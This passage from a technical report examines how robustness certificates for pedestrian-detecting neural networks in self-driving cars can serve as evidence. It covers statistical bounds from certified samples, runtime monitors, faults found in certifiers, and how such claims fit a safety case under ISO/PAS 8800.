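The argument is also weaker for clean accuracy than for certified accuracy. In the one-dimensional example, the most robust classifier still classifies every unaltered input correctly, although Zhang and Sun say that accuracy inevitably falls as robustness increases. Overlapping classes can explain why an image near a boundary has no certificate, but they don't fully explain why CIFAR-10 networks trained for certifiability misclassify so many more unaltered images.

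Robust accuracy must have some limit when the perturbation budget is large enough, and that limit will be lower where the images are ambiguous. A distant pedestrian who covers a few pixels may look like a post, so a higher-resolution camera could help more than a better training method. The limit is less severe for guarantees that hold for most inputs in the perturbation set instead of all of them. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) finds that the unavoidable error for these guarantees corresponds to a much smaller perturbation set.

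### When a certifiable network makes fewer errors

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often perturbations occur. Take two hypothetical networks:

| Network | Error on clean frames | Error on perturbed frames |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2% | 40% |
| Trained for certifiability | 5% | 10% |

If a share q of all frames is perturbed, the error rates are

$$\text{standard: } 0.02 + 0.38q \qquad\qquad \text{certifiable: } 0.05 + 0.05q.$$

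The two networks have equal error rates when the fraction of perturbed frames, q, is 0.03/0.33, or about 9%. If 1% of frames are perturbed, the standard network errs on 2.4% of frames and the certifiable one on just over 5%. If 20% are perturbed, the standard network errs on 9.6% and the certifiable one on 6%.

A perturbed frame here is one with a change harmful enough to produce the error rates in the right-hand column. Every camera frame contains random noise, but it is rarely that harmful, so it doesn't justify setting q to 100%.

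The break-even point is less favourable on CIFAR-10. Even if every perturbation fooled the standard network, the MTL-IBP network would make fewer errors only if more than 15% of images were perturbed at 2/255, or about half at 8/255. On the measured figures, the MTL-IBP network never breaks even with the PGD network at 2/255, because the PGD network is more accurate on both clean and attacked images.

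However, the share of frames with errors doesn't measure harm. As with SMIRK's misses, a 5% error rate may do little harm if the errors are scattered, but much more if they affect the same pedestrians in consecutive frames.

Weighting the errors by harm can move the break-even point far. If an error on a perturbed frame does ten times as much harm as one on a clean frame, the certifiable network is better once about 1% of frames are perturbed. If it does a tenth as much harm, the break-even point is 50%. The engineer therefore has to run both networks through the planner and controller to choose between them, and count the dangerous sequences of errors on clean and perturbed drives.

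## Generalising from certified samples to the operating domain

A frame that the car's camera captures after release will almost never lie in any of the certified sets, so a network certified on a million recorded frames could fail on the next one without contradicting any of the proofs. To make a claim about future frames, the engineer has to treat the recorded frames as a random sample of driving and use statistics.

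### What a run of successes supports

Suppose the verifier certifies all n frames in a sample. If the true share of certifiable frames is p, the probability of this result is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The table shows how many successes, with no failures, each claim needs. The computing times assume 191 seconds per image, the average for one of the larger detectors in IoUCert's tests.

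| Share to claim with 95% confidence | Successes needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 94.2% | 50 | 2.7 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 16 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 6.6 days |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 66 days |
| 99.9999% | about 3 million | 18 years |

A thousand computers could do the last calculation in a week, so collecting and labelling three million independent frames is harder. A single failure raises the requirement for 99.9% from 2,995 frames to 4,742. The engineer also has to fix the sample size in advance, because adding frames until the bound is good enough lowers the real confidence.

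At ten frames a second, even a share of 99.9999% allows one uncertified frame every 28 hours on average.

The same formula applies to ordinary tests. If a detector is right on 2,995 independent, unaltered frames, we can be 95% confident that its accuracy on such frames is at least 99.9%. A proof makes each success more informative because it covers a whole perturbation set, but it doesn't reduce the number of frames needed.

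### How a sample can mislead

The bound assumes that each frame is drawn independently and at random from the driving that the claim covers. IoUCert's 50-image samples excluded every image that the detector got wrong, so with a clean accuracy of 93%, the bound of 94.2% on those samples would fall to 88% of all frames. The engineer can avoid this bias by drawing the frames first and counting every wrong detection as a failure.

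Leaving out time-outs has a similar effect. In the wildfire study, it would raise the proved share for the blur property from 27% to 72%.

Video frames are rarely independent. At ten frames a second, 2,995 consecutive frames last five minutes and may show one street, in one kind of light, with the same few pedestrians. If each encounter with a pedestrian supplies m frames whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then n frames are worth roughly

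$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 encounters of 30 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth about 194, and the lower bound falls from 99.9% to 98.5%. A sample without failures gives no way to estimate ρ. The cautious choice is to count encounters instead of frames, which lowers the bound to 97.0%.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, report a belief that dependence between successive demands matters little when failures are rare, but call for further study. This is plausible for a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, which acts only occasionally, but much less so for images taken a tenth of a second apart.

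Rare objects may be missing from the sample. If one frame in 10,000 shows a person in a wheelchair, there is a 74% chance that 2,995 independent frames contain none. A valid bound of 99.9% is compatible with a detector that fails on every wheelchair user. To claim 99.9% for wheelchair users, the engineer needs 2,995 independent frames that show them.

Driving conditions can also change after release. Suppose 1% of frames now show a type of electric scooter that was absent from the sample, and nothing else has changed. The share of frames that could be uncertifiable then rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

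### Weighting cells by an operational profile

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose a detector fails on 0.1% of frames by day, 1% at dusk and 20% on wet nights. If a car records 90% of its frames by day, 9% at dusk and 1% on wet nights, the detector fails on 0.38% of frames overall. If the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%, the same detector fails on 3.3%.

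Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply this idea on a much finer scale. They divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same true label. For each cell i, they estimate the probability wᵢ that an input falls in it and the share λᵢ of its inputs that the network gets wrong. The overall error rate is then

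$$\lambda = \sum_i w_i\,\lambda_i.$$

Random sampling within a cell can supply λᵢ. So can a verifier, if the engineer counts the unproved part of the cell as wrong.

The method was first tested on points in a square, where the closest two points with different labels were about 0.004 apart. With 62,500 cells, it estimated an error rate of 0.49%, but the network's error rate on test data was 1.8%. If the test data represent the operational profile, as the method assumes, both figures estimate the same quantity and should roughly agree. The paper takes the gap as a sign that the network is robust, but a likely cause is the treatment of cells without data. Such a cell takes its "true" label from a majority vote of the network's own predictions, so a cell that the network gets completely wrong counts as completely right.

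The published upper bound, also 0.49%, looks too low as well. It equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance, but the formula requires the square root of the variance, which would give a bound of about 0.9% unless the table mislabels standard deviations as variances.

The method is impractical for camera images. If we split the range of each of the 1,082,880 values in a SMIRK camera frame in two, the number of cells has more than 300,000 digits. Almost all of these cells are empty, and their labels come from the network under assessment. The method also requires one true label per cell, which is awkward for a detector because the correct box shifts slightly whenever the pedestrian moves.

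Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each image, either a handwritten digit or a small photograph from CIFAR-10, to 8 or 16 numbers and examined only the most probable cells. They estimated error rates of 3.7% for the digits and 23.4% for CIFAR-10, without confidence limits. They suggest covering cells that hold 99% of the profile and counting the rest as failures, but then no one could claim an error rate below 1%.

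### Combining test results with prior evidence

In the 2020 safety framework by Zhao and colleagues, an assessor starts with a prior belief about the network and updates it with test results. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and choosing these probabilities for convenience can make the result too optimistic. The framework therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only part of the prior belief and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with that part.

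Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most a higher value q. The worst case puts all of θ at exactly ε and the remaining doubt just above q. After n independent inputs without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most q is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-q)^n}.$$

If the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the failure rate is at most 0.01%, then 830 inputs without a failure give 95% confidence that it is at most 0.1%. If the prior confidence is only 50%, the assessor needs 3,270 inputs without a failure, more than the 2,995 that the binomial bound requires with no prior belief. Prior evidence therefore reduces the amount of testing needed only if it is strong.

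The framework uses a one-dimensional example to show how certificates could supply this evidence. Inputs lie on a line, and a verifier proves robustness in an interval around each tested point. If the intervals cover 99% of the line and inputs are evenly spread, at most 1% of future inputs can fail. This bound assumes that the verifier is sound and that the true label never changes within an interval, so the remaining doubt, 1 − θ, must include the chance that either assumption is false.

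The illustration doesn't carry over to images. An L-infinity ball of radius 11.2 grey levels around a 128 by 128 colour image covers so little of the image space that its share, written as a decimal, begins with more than 50,000 zeros. A billion such balls would still leave almost all of the space uncovered, so the bound on the failure rate would be close to 100%. Real images occupy only a small part of the space, but nobody knows the shape of that part well enough to measure how much of it the balls cover. For a camera network, most of the prior confidence would have to come from other evidence, such as expert judgement of the development process. Zhao and colleagues call linking such evidence to a failure rate an open challenge.

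### A guarantee for confident predictions

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) reduces each image to two numbers, the network's confidence in its answer and the distance to the nearest image with a different answer. This avoids dividing up the image space. A counterexample is an image with confidence at least κ and distance below ρ. On a graph of the two numbers, the counterexamples for any κ and ρ fill a simple corner-shaped region.

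Because the regions are so simple, a large enough random sample will, with high confidence, hit every region that has a probability of at least ε. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels. If no sampled image falls in the region for a given κ and ρ, then

$$\Pr(\text{distance} < \rho \mid \text{confidence} \ge \kappa) < \frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}},$$

where p_min is a lower limit on the share of images with a confidence of at least κ.

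Blohm and colleagues used a verifier and 31,635 samples to bound this probability at 5% with 99% confidence. For a single κ and ρ chosen in advance, the binomial bound would need only 90 images on which the network is confident enough. The larger sample makes the bound hold for every permitted combination of κ and ρ at once. Verifying that sample at 191 seconds per image would take 70 days, and finding each distance requires several verifier runs.

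For larger networks, an attack replaced the verifier, and 989,534 samples were used to reach a bound of 1%. Because an attack can miss the nearest counterexample, this bound covers only how often that attack succeeds within ρ. Counterexamples within ρ could exist for a larger share of inputs.

The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the images must be independent. Blohm and colleagues didn't have enough independent images, so they added random noise to images from their validation data. Noisy copies of one photograph, like neighbouring video frames, add little information about new scenes. In 211 of 230 trials on digits and small photographs, the results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee. The other 19 are 8% of the trials, while the chosen confidence allows 1%. Blohm and colleagues suspect that some validation sets differed from the true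 distribution, and count five unexplained violations in the remaining 180 trials.

Their theorem for changed conditions shows how sensitive the guarantee is. If the probability of any event can differ by up to Λ between the sampled and the real distribution, the bound becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon + \Lambda}{p_{\min} - \Lambda}.$$

With the settings for the larger networks (ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01), a Λ of 0.1% raises the bound from 1% to 12%. A Λ of 0.5% raises it above 100%, which makes it uninformative.

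*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an earlier method that saves computation by estimating local robustness for only some of the sampled inputs. A linear model predicts the robustness of the rest from the network's score margins, so the result also depends on how well that model fits.

### Cheap proxy certificates

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace most of the computation in randomized smoothing with a lightweight test called a proxy. The proxy adds noise to the input once and accepts the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold.

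To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. They then choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the images that fail the certificate, because only those images can lead to a false approval. This guarantees that, for a new image that an attacker may alter within the L2 radius r, the probability that the prediction has flipped and the proxy still approves it is at most α, which they set to 5%.

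This probability is an average over new images, possible calibration sets and the random noise, so it does not guarantee anything about a particular image or class. If pedestrians in wheelchairs appear in 1% of images, the proxy could wrongly approve all of those images, and the errors would account for only one of the five permitted percentage points.

The 5% is also a share of all images, not of approved ones. At a radius of 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of unaltered images. If it approved the same share under attack, up to 9% of its approvals could be wrong without violating the guarantee. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet photographs, with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

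| L2 radius | Certified by smoothing | Approved by proxy | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | no result | no result |

The method's correction for attacks explains the missing result. At a radius of 0.75, the correction lowers the permitted rate of false approvals on the calibration images from 5% to 0.08%, and at least 1,200 images are needed to show a rate that low. With a stricter α of 0.1%, even the radius of 0.14 would require about 2,700 images.

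The headline 1,950-fold reduction counts only the certification step, which falls from 1,950 network evaluations per image to one. The method still uses 50 evaluations to choose the label, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51, a factor of 39. At ten frames a second, a car would need 510 evaluations a second instead of 20,000. A second mode, which runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image, certified 72.4% of images, but the reduction was only a factor of 2.4.

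Zargarbashi and colleagues tested image and text classifiers, not detectors. They suggest using their method where a bounded error rate is tolerable, such as in auditing large datasets. Its average false-approval rate can be up to 5%, which is far too high for the method to be the only evidence for emergency braking in a safety case.

### Certified frames and wrong detections

A certified prediction can be wrong. In the ImageNet test at a radius of 0.14, smoothing certified 70.1% of the images, but only 56.1% were both certified and correctly classified. One in five certified images was therefore misclassified, and would stay misclassified under any perturbation within that radius.

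On recorded frames, the engineer can exclude certified answers that are wrong by requiring them to match a human label. A new scene has no label, so a check run while driving can show that the detector's answer is stable but not that it is correct.

A detector can be both correct and certified on a high share of frames and still have a high error rate in a particular new place. If one frame in 2,000 comes from an unlit underpass, the detector could miss every pedestrian there and still be correct and certifiable on 99.9% of all frames.

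Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in a position paper that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks. A manager who reads that 99.9% of frames are certified may well conclude that the detector is wrong on only one frame in a thousand, wherever the car drives.

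## Checking each input while driving

A sample of recorded frames gives a failure rate for driving in general, but the car has to act on the frame it has just received. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) proposes testing local robustness around each new input and treating a failure as a warning. The proposal is based on the observation that the smallest change to an image that altered a classifier's answer was much larger for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, including adversarial examples.

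### A stable answer can be wrong

With no human label on the road, the check can only require the network to keep its own answer.

A pass still proves that if noise or an attacker has altered the frame by at most ε, the network would have given the unaltered frame the same answer, because that frame lies inside the certified norm ball. Whether the answer is right depends on the network's ordinary accuracy.

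For example, a car might approach two pedestrians with a detector that reports boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. The first pedestrian wears dark clothing, and no candidate box near them scores above 0.05. A verifier proves that no change in the perturbation set can raise any of these scores above 0.2, so the miss is stable and passes the check. The second pedestrian gets a correct box with a confidence of 0.55, but some change in the set could lower it to 0.45, so the check fails. The car is therefore warned about the pedestrian it detected but not the one it missed.

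An attacker who can alter the frame by more than ε may be able to find an image on which the wrong answer is stable.

### What fits into a tenth of a second

At ten frames a second, the check has to finish within 0.1 seconds. IoUCert's average times ranged from 4 seconds to almost 15 minutes per image, and smoothing a detector requires running it about 2,000 times per frame.

A network with a known Lipschitz bound is much faster to check. The car runs the network once and compares the gaps between the network's scores with the bound times ε. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, measured about 8 milliseconds per output for this comparison, including the time to read and print text. The comparison time doesn't depend on the size of the network.

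*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that looks for evidence of instability in the inputs a network has already received. Clemont stores each input with the network's output and raises an alarm when a new input lies within ε of a stored one but has a clearly different output. It doesn't need access to the network's internals, so it works for networks with more than 350 million parameters.

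| Check | Time per frame | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete verification | Seconds to minutes, even for small detectors | No change in the set alters the answer |
| Randomized smoothing | About 2,000 network evaluations | The smoothed answer is stable, at a stated confidence |
| Lipschitz bound | One evaluation plus a few milliseconds | No change in the L2 ball alters the answer |
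| Clemont | 0.62 s in one test with 16 threads | No similar stored input had a different answer |

The Clemont figure comes from a sequence of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, for which that version needed 65 GB of memory. Gupta and colleagues found that comparing each image with all the stored ones was faster for sequences this short, but each new image then needs more comparisons than the last. Storing an hour of frames from a camera like SMIRK's would take about 39 GB at one byte per value.

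Clemont did find many violations in image sequences that included attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the violation rate was 0.948 for an ordinary classifier and 0.196 for a highly robust one. (The published table labels these figures as percentages, but they are evidently shares, since the paper calls the robust models' violations "considerable".)

A run without alarms shows only that no conflicting pair has occurred. Successive frames from a moving car may differ so much that there are hardly any pairs to compare. Clemont can instead compare short numerical summaries of the images, which another network computes, so that successive frames of one street could count as similar. But when Gupta and colleagues tested this version on artificially corrupted images, the violation rate usually fell as the corruption became more severe. They suspect that badly corrupted images no longer counted as similar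 to the originals. In a car, such a monitor might give fewer warnings as fog thickened.

### Faults in the certifier itself

An online certificate can be wrong if the program that issues it has a fault. Tobler and colleagues found three faults in an earlier Lipschitz certifier by Leino and colleagues, and each could make it certify answers that weren't robust.

- To avoid dividing by zero, the program added a small constant during its calculation of the Lipschitz bound. For layers with very small weights, this constant made the bound too low. Tobler and colleagues exploited the fault by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubling them in the next, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of test images were correct and robust at an L2 budget of 1.58. Attacks within that budget succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000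 images.
- The program was meant to compare the top score with all the others, but it left out any score equal to the top one. If all scores were equal, nothing remained to compare, and it certified the answer at every budget. An attacker who knows the network can search for an input that produces such a tie.
- For extremely small weights, rounding reduced the Lipschitz bound to zero, so every answer passed.

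Their own certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a formal specification. The proof covers the code itself, though they assume a few standard mathematical facts.

They also replaced power iteration with Gram iteration for calculating how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. Power iteration approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an unsafe bound. Gram iteration approaches it from above, so the bound is safe even if the calculation stops early. For example, if a layer doubles one of its two inputs and leaves the other unchanged, the true value is 2. Power iteration, starting from two equal inputs, gives 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997 in its first three steps. Gram iteration gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

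This calculation took between 17 minutes and 19 hours per network, but it happens only once, before the car drives. With the safer bounds, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.141 was 35.95%, only 0.22 percentage points below the earlier certifier's estimate.

The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which excludes typical camera detectors, and its proof assumes exact arithmetic. The certifier in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* accounts for rounding and also takes only milliseconds per input, but its machine-checked proof covers only the theory. The Python program that applies the theory is unverified. An engineer currently has to choose between verified code that ignores the network's rounding and unverified code that accounts for it.

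### Do wrong answers fail the check?

Tobler and colleagues' results also show how well a robustness check separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers report each network's accuracy, the share of images certified, and the share both certified and correct. The other shares, such as images certified but wrongly classified, can be found by subtraction.

| Images and L2 budget | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that concern a wrong answer |
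|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | 97% | 21% | 4% | 30% |
| Clothing, 0.25 | 89% | 38% | 16% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 62% | 24% | 54% | 60% |

Wrong answers fail the check much more often than right ones, which supports the 2020 proposal, but between a fifth and two fifths of wrong answers still pass. On digits, where the network makes few errors, 70% of the alarms are for correct answers. The networks tested are small classifiers trained for robustness, so the percentages would differ for a road detector.

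*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the wider field and finds conflicting results. In an earlier study, Ferreira and others retested several monitors that had performed well in their original papers and got unsatisfactory results. Researchers have mostly used checks based on input perturbations to detect adversarial inputs, so there is less evidence about how well these checks detect ordinary errors.

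Ferreira and colleagues also distinguish detecting unusual inputs from detecting wrong predictions. Because a network can be right about an unusual scene and wrong about a familiar one, they recommend judging a monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses robustness to prevent unnecessary warnings about familiar inputs. Its monitor records which neurons are active on the training images and warns when a new pattern appears. Inputs sufficiently similar to the training data provably cause no warning. In a laboratory driving test, the monitor gave false warnings on 0.62% of inputs within the intended conditions. It warned substantially more often in the dark, at a construction site and on ice. The test was preliminary, and the proof does not guarantee that the monitor detects every change.

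### An alarm every second

If 10% of ordinary frames fail the check, a camera running at ten frames a second triggers one alarm per second on average. Even a failure rate of 0.62% would mean an alarm every 16 seconds. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a failure rate of one in 36,000.

One remedy is to warn only after several consecutive failures. How well this works depends on whether failures persist from frame to frame. The table is calculated for a 10% frame failure rate. In the third column, when one frame fails, the next has an 80% chance of failing too. The last column shows how far a car at 15 m/s travels between the first failure and the warning.

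| Failures required | Alarms per hour, independent failures | Alarms per hour, persistent failures | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every failed frame) | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0 m |
| 3 in a row | 32 | 461 | 3 m |
| 5 in a row | 0.3 | 295 | 6 m |
| 10 in a row | practically none | 97 | 13.5 m |

Waiting for five failures in a row reduces the alarms to about one every three hours if failures are independent. If failures persist, which is more realistic for video, there is still one alarm every 12 seconds.

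The engineer can also limit the check to situations where an error would be dangerous. For the braking car, these are frames where a pedestrian could be in its path at around the stopping distance. The check must include weak candidate boxes throughout that area, because checking only reported pedestrians can't reveal that a small change might have hidden one.

The right number of alarms depends on what the car does in response. According to Ferreira and colleagues, complex vision-based systems usually hand control to a person or brake hard. Handing over is hazardous when the person has little time to react, and emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway. A simpler backup controller would help, but it also needs the positions of obstacles.

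Milder responses make false alarms easier to tolerate. For example, the car could slow from 15 to 12 m/s, which cuts its stopping distance from 26 to 18 m, or rely on another sensor until the check passes again. Engineers can test whether a response helps by running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor and counting the collisions avoided and the unnecessary interventions.

### Making perception supply the evidence

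In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) propose a monitor that requires positive evidence that the road is clear. They want it to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a monitor with its own perception can't achieve all three goals, because even distinguishing snowflakes from obstacles requires complex software.

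In their design, the main driving system does the complex work and submits a selection of lidar points to the monitor. The sensor signs the points digitally, so the driving system can omit points but can't invent them. Before the car may continue, the monitor checks three conditions:

- Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane ahead.
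- No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

The monitor blocks the car from continuing even when the neural network confidently misses a pedestrian. Suppose the car needs 26.25 m to stop, the largest permitted gap is 30 cm, and a pedestrian 50 cm wide stands 20 m ahead. If the driving system includes the points on the pedestrian, they are within the stopping distance. If it leaves them out, the pedestrian's outline creates a gap about 66 cm wide at the stopping distance, which exceeds the limit.

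The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the lidar controller and its libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automated solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. They tested the system on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. With the confetti, the monitor accepted the evidence when the road was clear. When they made the controller wrongly discard points on the cables, the monitor rejected the evidence.

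The guarantee covers only obstacles that exceed the permitted gaps in both width and height, so it may not cover a thin pole. The monitor checks each frame separately and can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock. The sensor, brakes and steering still have to work.

The driving system can also stop unnecessarily, because a beam counts as evidence only if something beyond the stopping distance reflects it. If a lidar is mounted 1.8 m above a flat road, a beam that is still 1.7 m high at 26 m would travel roughly another 450 m before reaching the road, which is beyond the range of most automotive sensors. On an open road, the system might therefore have no evidence for the top of the lane area.

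What happens after a rejection matters as much as the check itself. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a YOLO detector for railway signals. Its checker looks for expected shapes in the detected region and discards the detection if it can't find them. The researchers ran 500 simulations per setting with a safety shield that had the signals' locations and stopped the train if no signal was detected there.

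The checker rejected every false detection, but it also rejected many correct ones. With the shield alone, 82.8% of the runs were safe. Adding the checker lowered this to 63.0%, because it sometimes discarded a correctly detected stop signal. If the train had already seen that signal permit it to proceed, the shield could then let it run past. When Gruteser and colleagues exempted stop signals from the check, 80.4% of the runs were safe. Discarding a detection could therefore keep the train moving, whereas Jackson and colleagues' design stops the car when evidence is missing.

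## Writing the certificate into the safety case and challenging it

In a safety case, a certificate is one piece of evidence for a written claim. An assessor has to judge the claim as well as the proof, because developers can attach a valid proof to a claim it doesn't support.

### What the standards require, recommend and permit

International standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission.

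The most directly relevant standard is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), which covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its requirements matter only to a developer who has decided to seek a proof. To prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs, the developer must state a stability property, which specifies how far the output may vary over a given domain. The developer must also define that domain by clear attributes, such as a range of rotation angles. ISO/IEC recommends bounding these attributes and using training data that represent the data expected in use. The developer may choose which formal method to use.

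ISO/IEC also warns that local guarantees do not extend to other samples. It counts an inconclusive result as a possible outcome, along with a proof and a counterexample, so a developer who follows the standard has no reason to hide undecided frames.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) is a specification on the safety of AI systems in road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a failed processor, and ISO 21448 (2022), which covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. A detector that loses a pedestrian because of ordinary sensor noise falls under ISO 21448.

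ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for AI systems because their uses vary widely and the technology changes quickly. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore concentrates on helping developers build a safety argument for their own project, and each developer has to justify the perturbation budget and the share of frames that must be certified. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification recommends deriving safety requirements from several inputs, including the definition of the input space and weaknesses found in operation. A perturbation set could be part of that definition. ISO's examples of optional guidance include ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an overview of robustness assessment, but not Part 2, which covers formal methods. ISO's catalogue lists the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, so a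 safety case should state which edition it follows.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over, have no breakdown of the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that this breakdown already exists. A perception contract can supply part of it.

UL 4600, the American standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case but lets the developer choose much of the evidence. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. This requirement applies to the vehicle, so a certificate for one network could support only part of the manufacturer's case. Developers of other automated driving systems need to check which UN rules apply to them.

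### Repairing "the detector is robust"

"The detector is robust" is a poor claim because nobody could refute it. If an assessor finds a failure, the developer can always reply that the claim was about a different network version, a smaller input change or another kind of error.

Suppose the braking car uses a detector small enough for current verifiers, and the developer wants to show that exposure errors won't make it brake too late. With invented figures, a better claim would be:

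"We tested network file PD-3.2, as compiled in build 118, on 1,000 frames. Each frame shows a pedestrian 26 to 30 m ahead and comes from a different pedestrian encounter, drawn at random from daytime test drives. We modelled exposure error by multiplying all pixel values by a factor between 0.8 and 1.25 and clipping them at white. For 812 frames, the verifier proved that, for every factor in this range, the final output includes a pedestrian box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and at least 0.91 of the annotated height. The detector failed on 70 frames without any exposure change. The verifier found counterexamples for 61 frames and could not decide the remaining 57 within 1,000 seconds each."

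With the gamma correction used earlier, these factors correspond to between 61% and 163% of the correct exposure. The claim specifies the network version, the property, the perturbation set, the sample and the unknowns, so an assessor can check each of them. The certificate can't support the argument alone, because the car needs another safeguard, such as an independent lidar check, for the 188 frames without a proof.

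The table sets out this part of the safety argument.

| Part of the argument | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Exposure errors do not make the car brake too late for a pedestrian | The certificate, plus tests of the second safeguard |
| Context | Dry roads by day, at up to 54 km/h | Definition of the operational design domain |
| Certificate | The repaired claim above | Verifier log for all 1,000 frames |
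| Assumption about the property | A box with at least 0.91 of the true height lets the car brake in time | Contract analysis and braking tests on a closed track |
| Assumption about the set | Real exposure errors stay within the stated range, and the formula reproduces them | Exposure logs, and a still scene recorded at known exposures |
| Assumption about the labels | The annotated boxes and distances are correct | Two independent annotators and a separate distance measurement |
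| Assumption about the network | The car runs the network that the verifier analysed | File checksum, build record and a margin for rounding |
| Assumption about the verifier | It never certifies a false property | Trials with known counterexamples, and a second verifier |
| Assumption about the sample | The encounters represent the driving in the context | Sampling plan and operational profile |
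| Assumption about later components | The tracker does not discard or delay the box | Recorded sequences replayed through the tracker |

An August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 gives examples of "assurance claim points", which mark places in an argument that need their own justification. The examples include an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. For this detector, the developer could add justifications for the assumed range of exposures, the inference from box height to timely braking, and the verifier log.

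### How an assessor can challenge the claim

The assessor should start with the quick checks that could make the rest unnecessary. If the car runs a different network from the one certified, there is little point in examining the proofs.

| Question, in order | Document that answers it | Finding that defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is this the network in the car? | Build record and checksum | A different file, or a different number format with no margin for it |
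| 2. Would the car be safe whenever the property holds? | Contract analysis | An output that satisfies the property but makes the car brake too late |
| 3. Does the set match the sensor? | Calibration report | Ordinary recordings that fall outside the set |
| 4. How did the developer choose the frames? | Sampling plan, dated before the run | Frames removed or replaced after the results were known |
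| 5. Do the counts add up? | Verifier log | Wrong or undecided frames missing from the total |
| 6. Can someone else reproduce the proofs? | Tool version, settings and input files | A counterexample to a certified frame |
| 7. Does the rest of the system use the box in time? | Tracker and planner tests | A sequence in which braking starts too late despite a certified box |
| 8. What has changed since the run? | Change log and field reports | A new network, camera or compiler without a new proof |

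For question 5, leaving out the 70 wrong detections and the 57 undecided frames would raise the certified share from 81% to 93%.

For question 6, the assessor can draw 60 certified frames at random and repeat the proofs with another verifier. If 5% of the certificates were false, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The assessor should also attack the certified frames, because a successful attack within the set refutes the certificate.

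A wrong annotation invalidates the result for only one frame, but a valid counterexample to a certified frame shows that something is wrong with the verifier, its settings or the network file. The assessor then can't rely on any of the 812 proofs until the developer has found the cause.

ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in the software tools that support AI development, and verifiers are such tools. The specification also covers retraining, revalidation and reapproval after release.

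### Certificates alongside tests and field data

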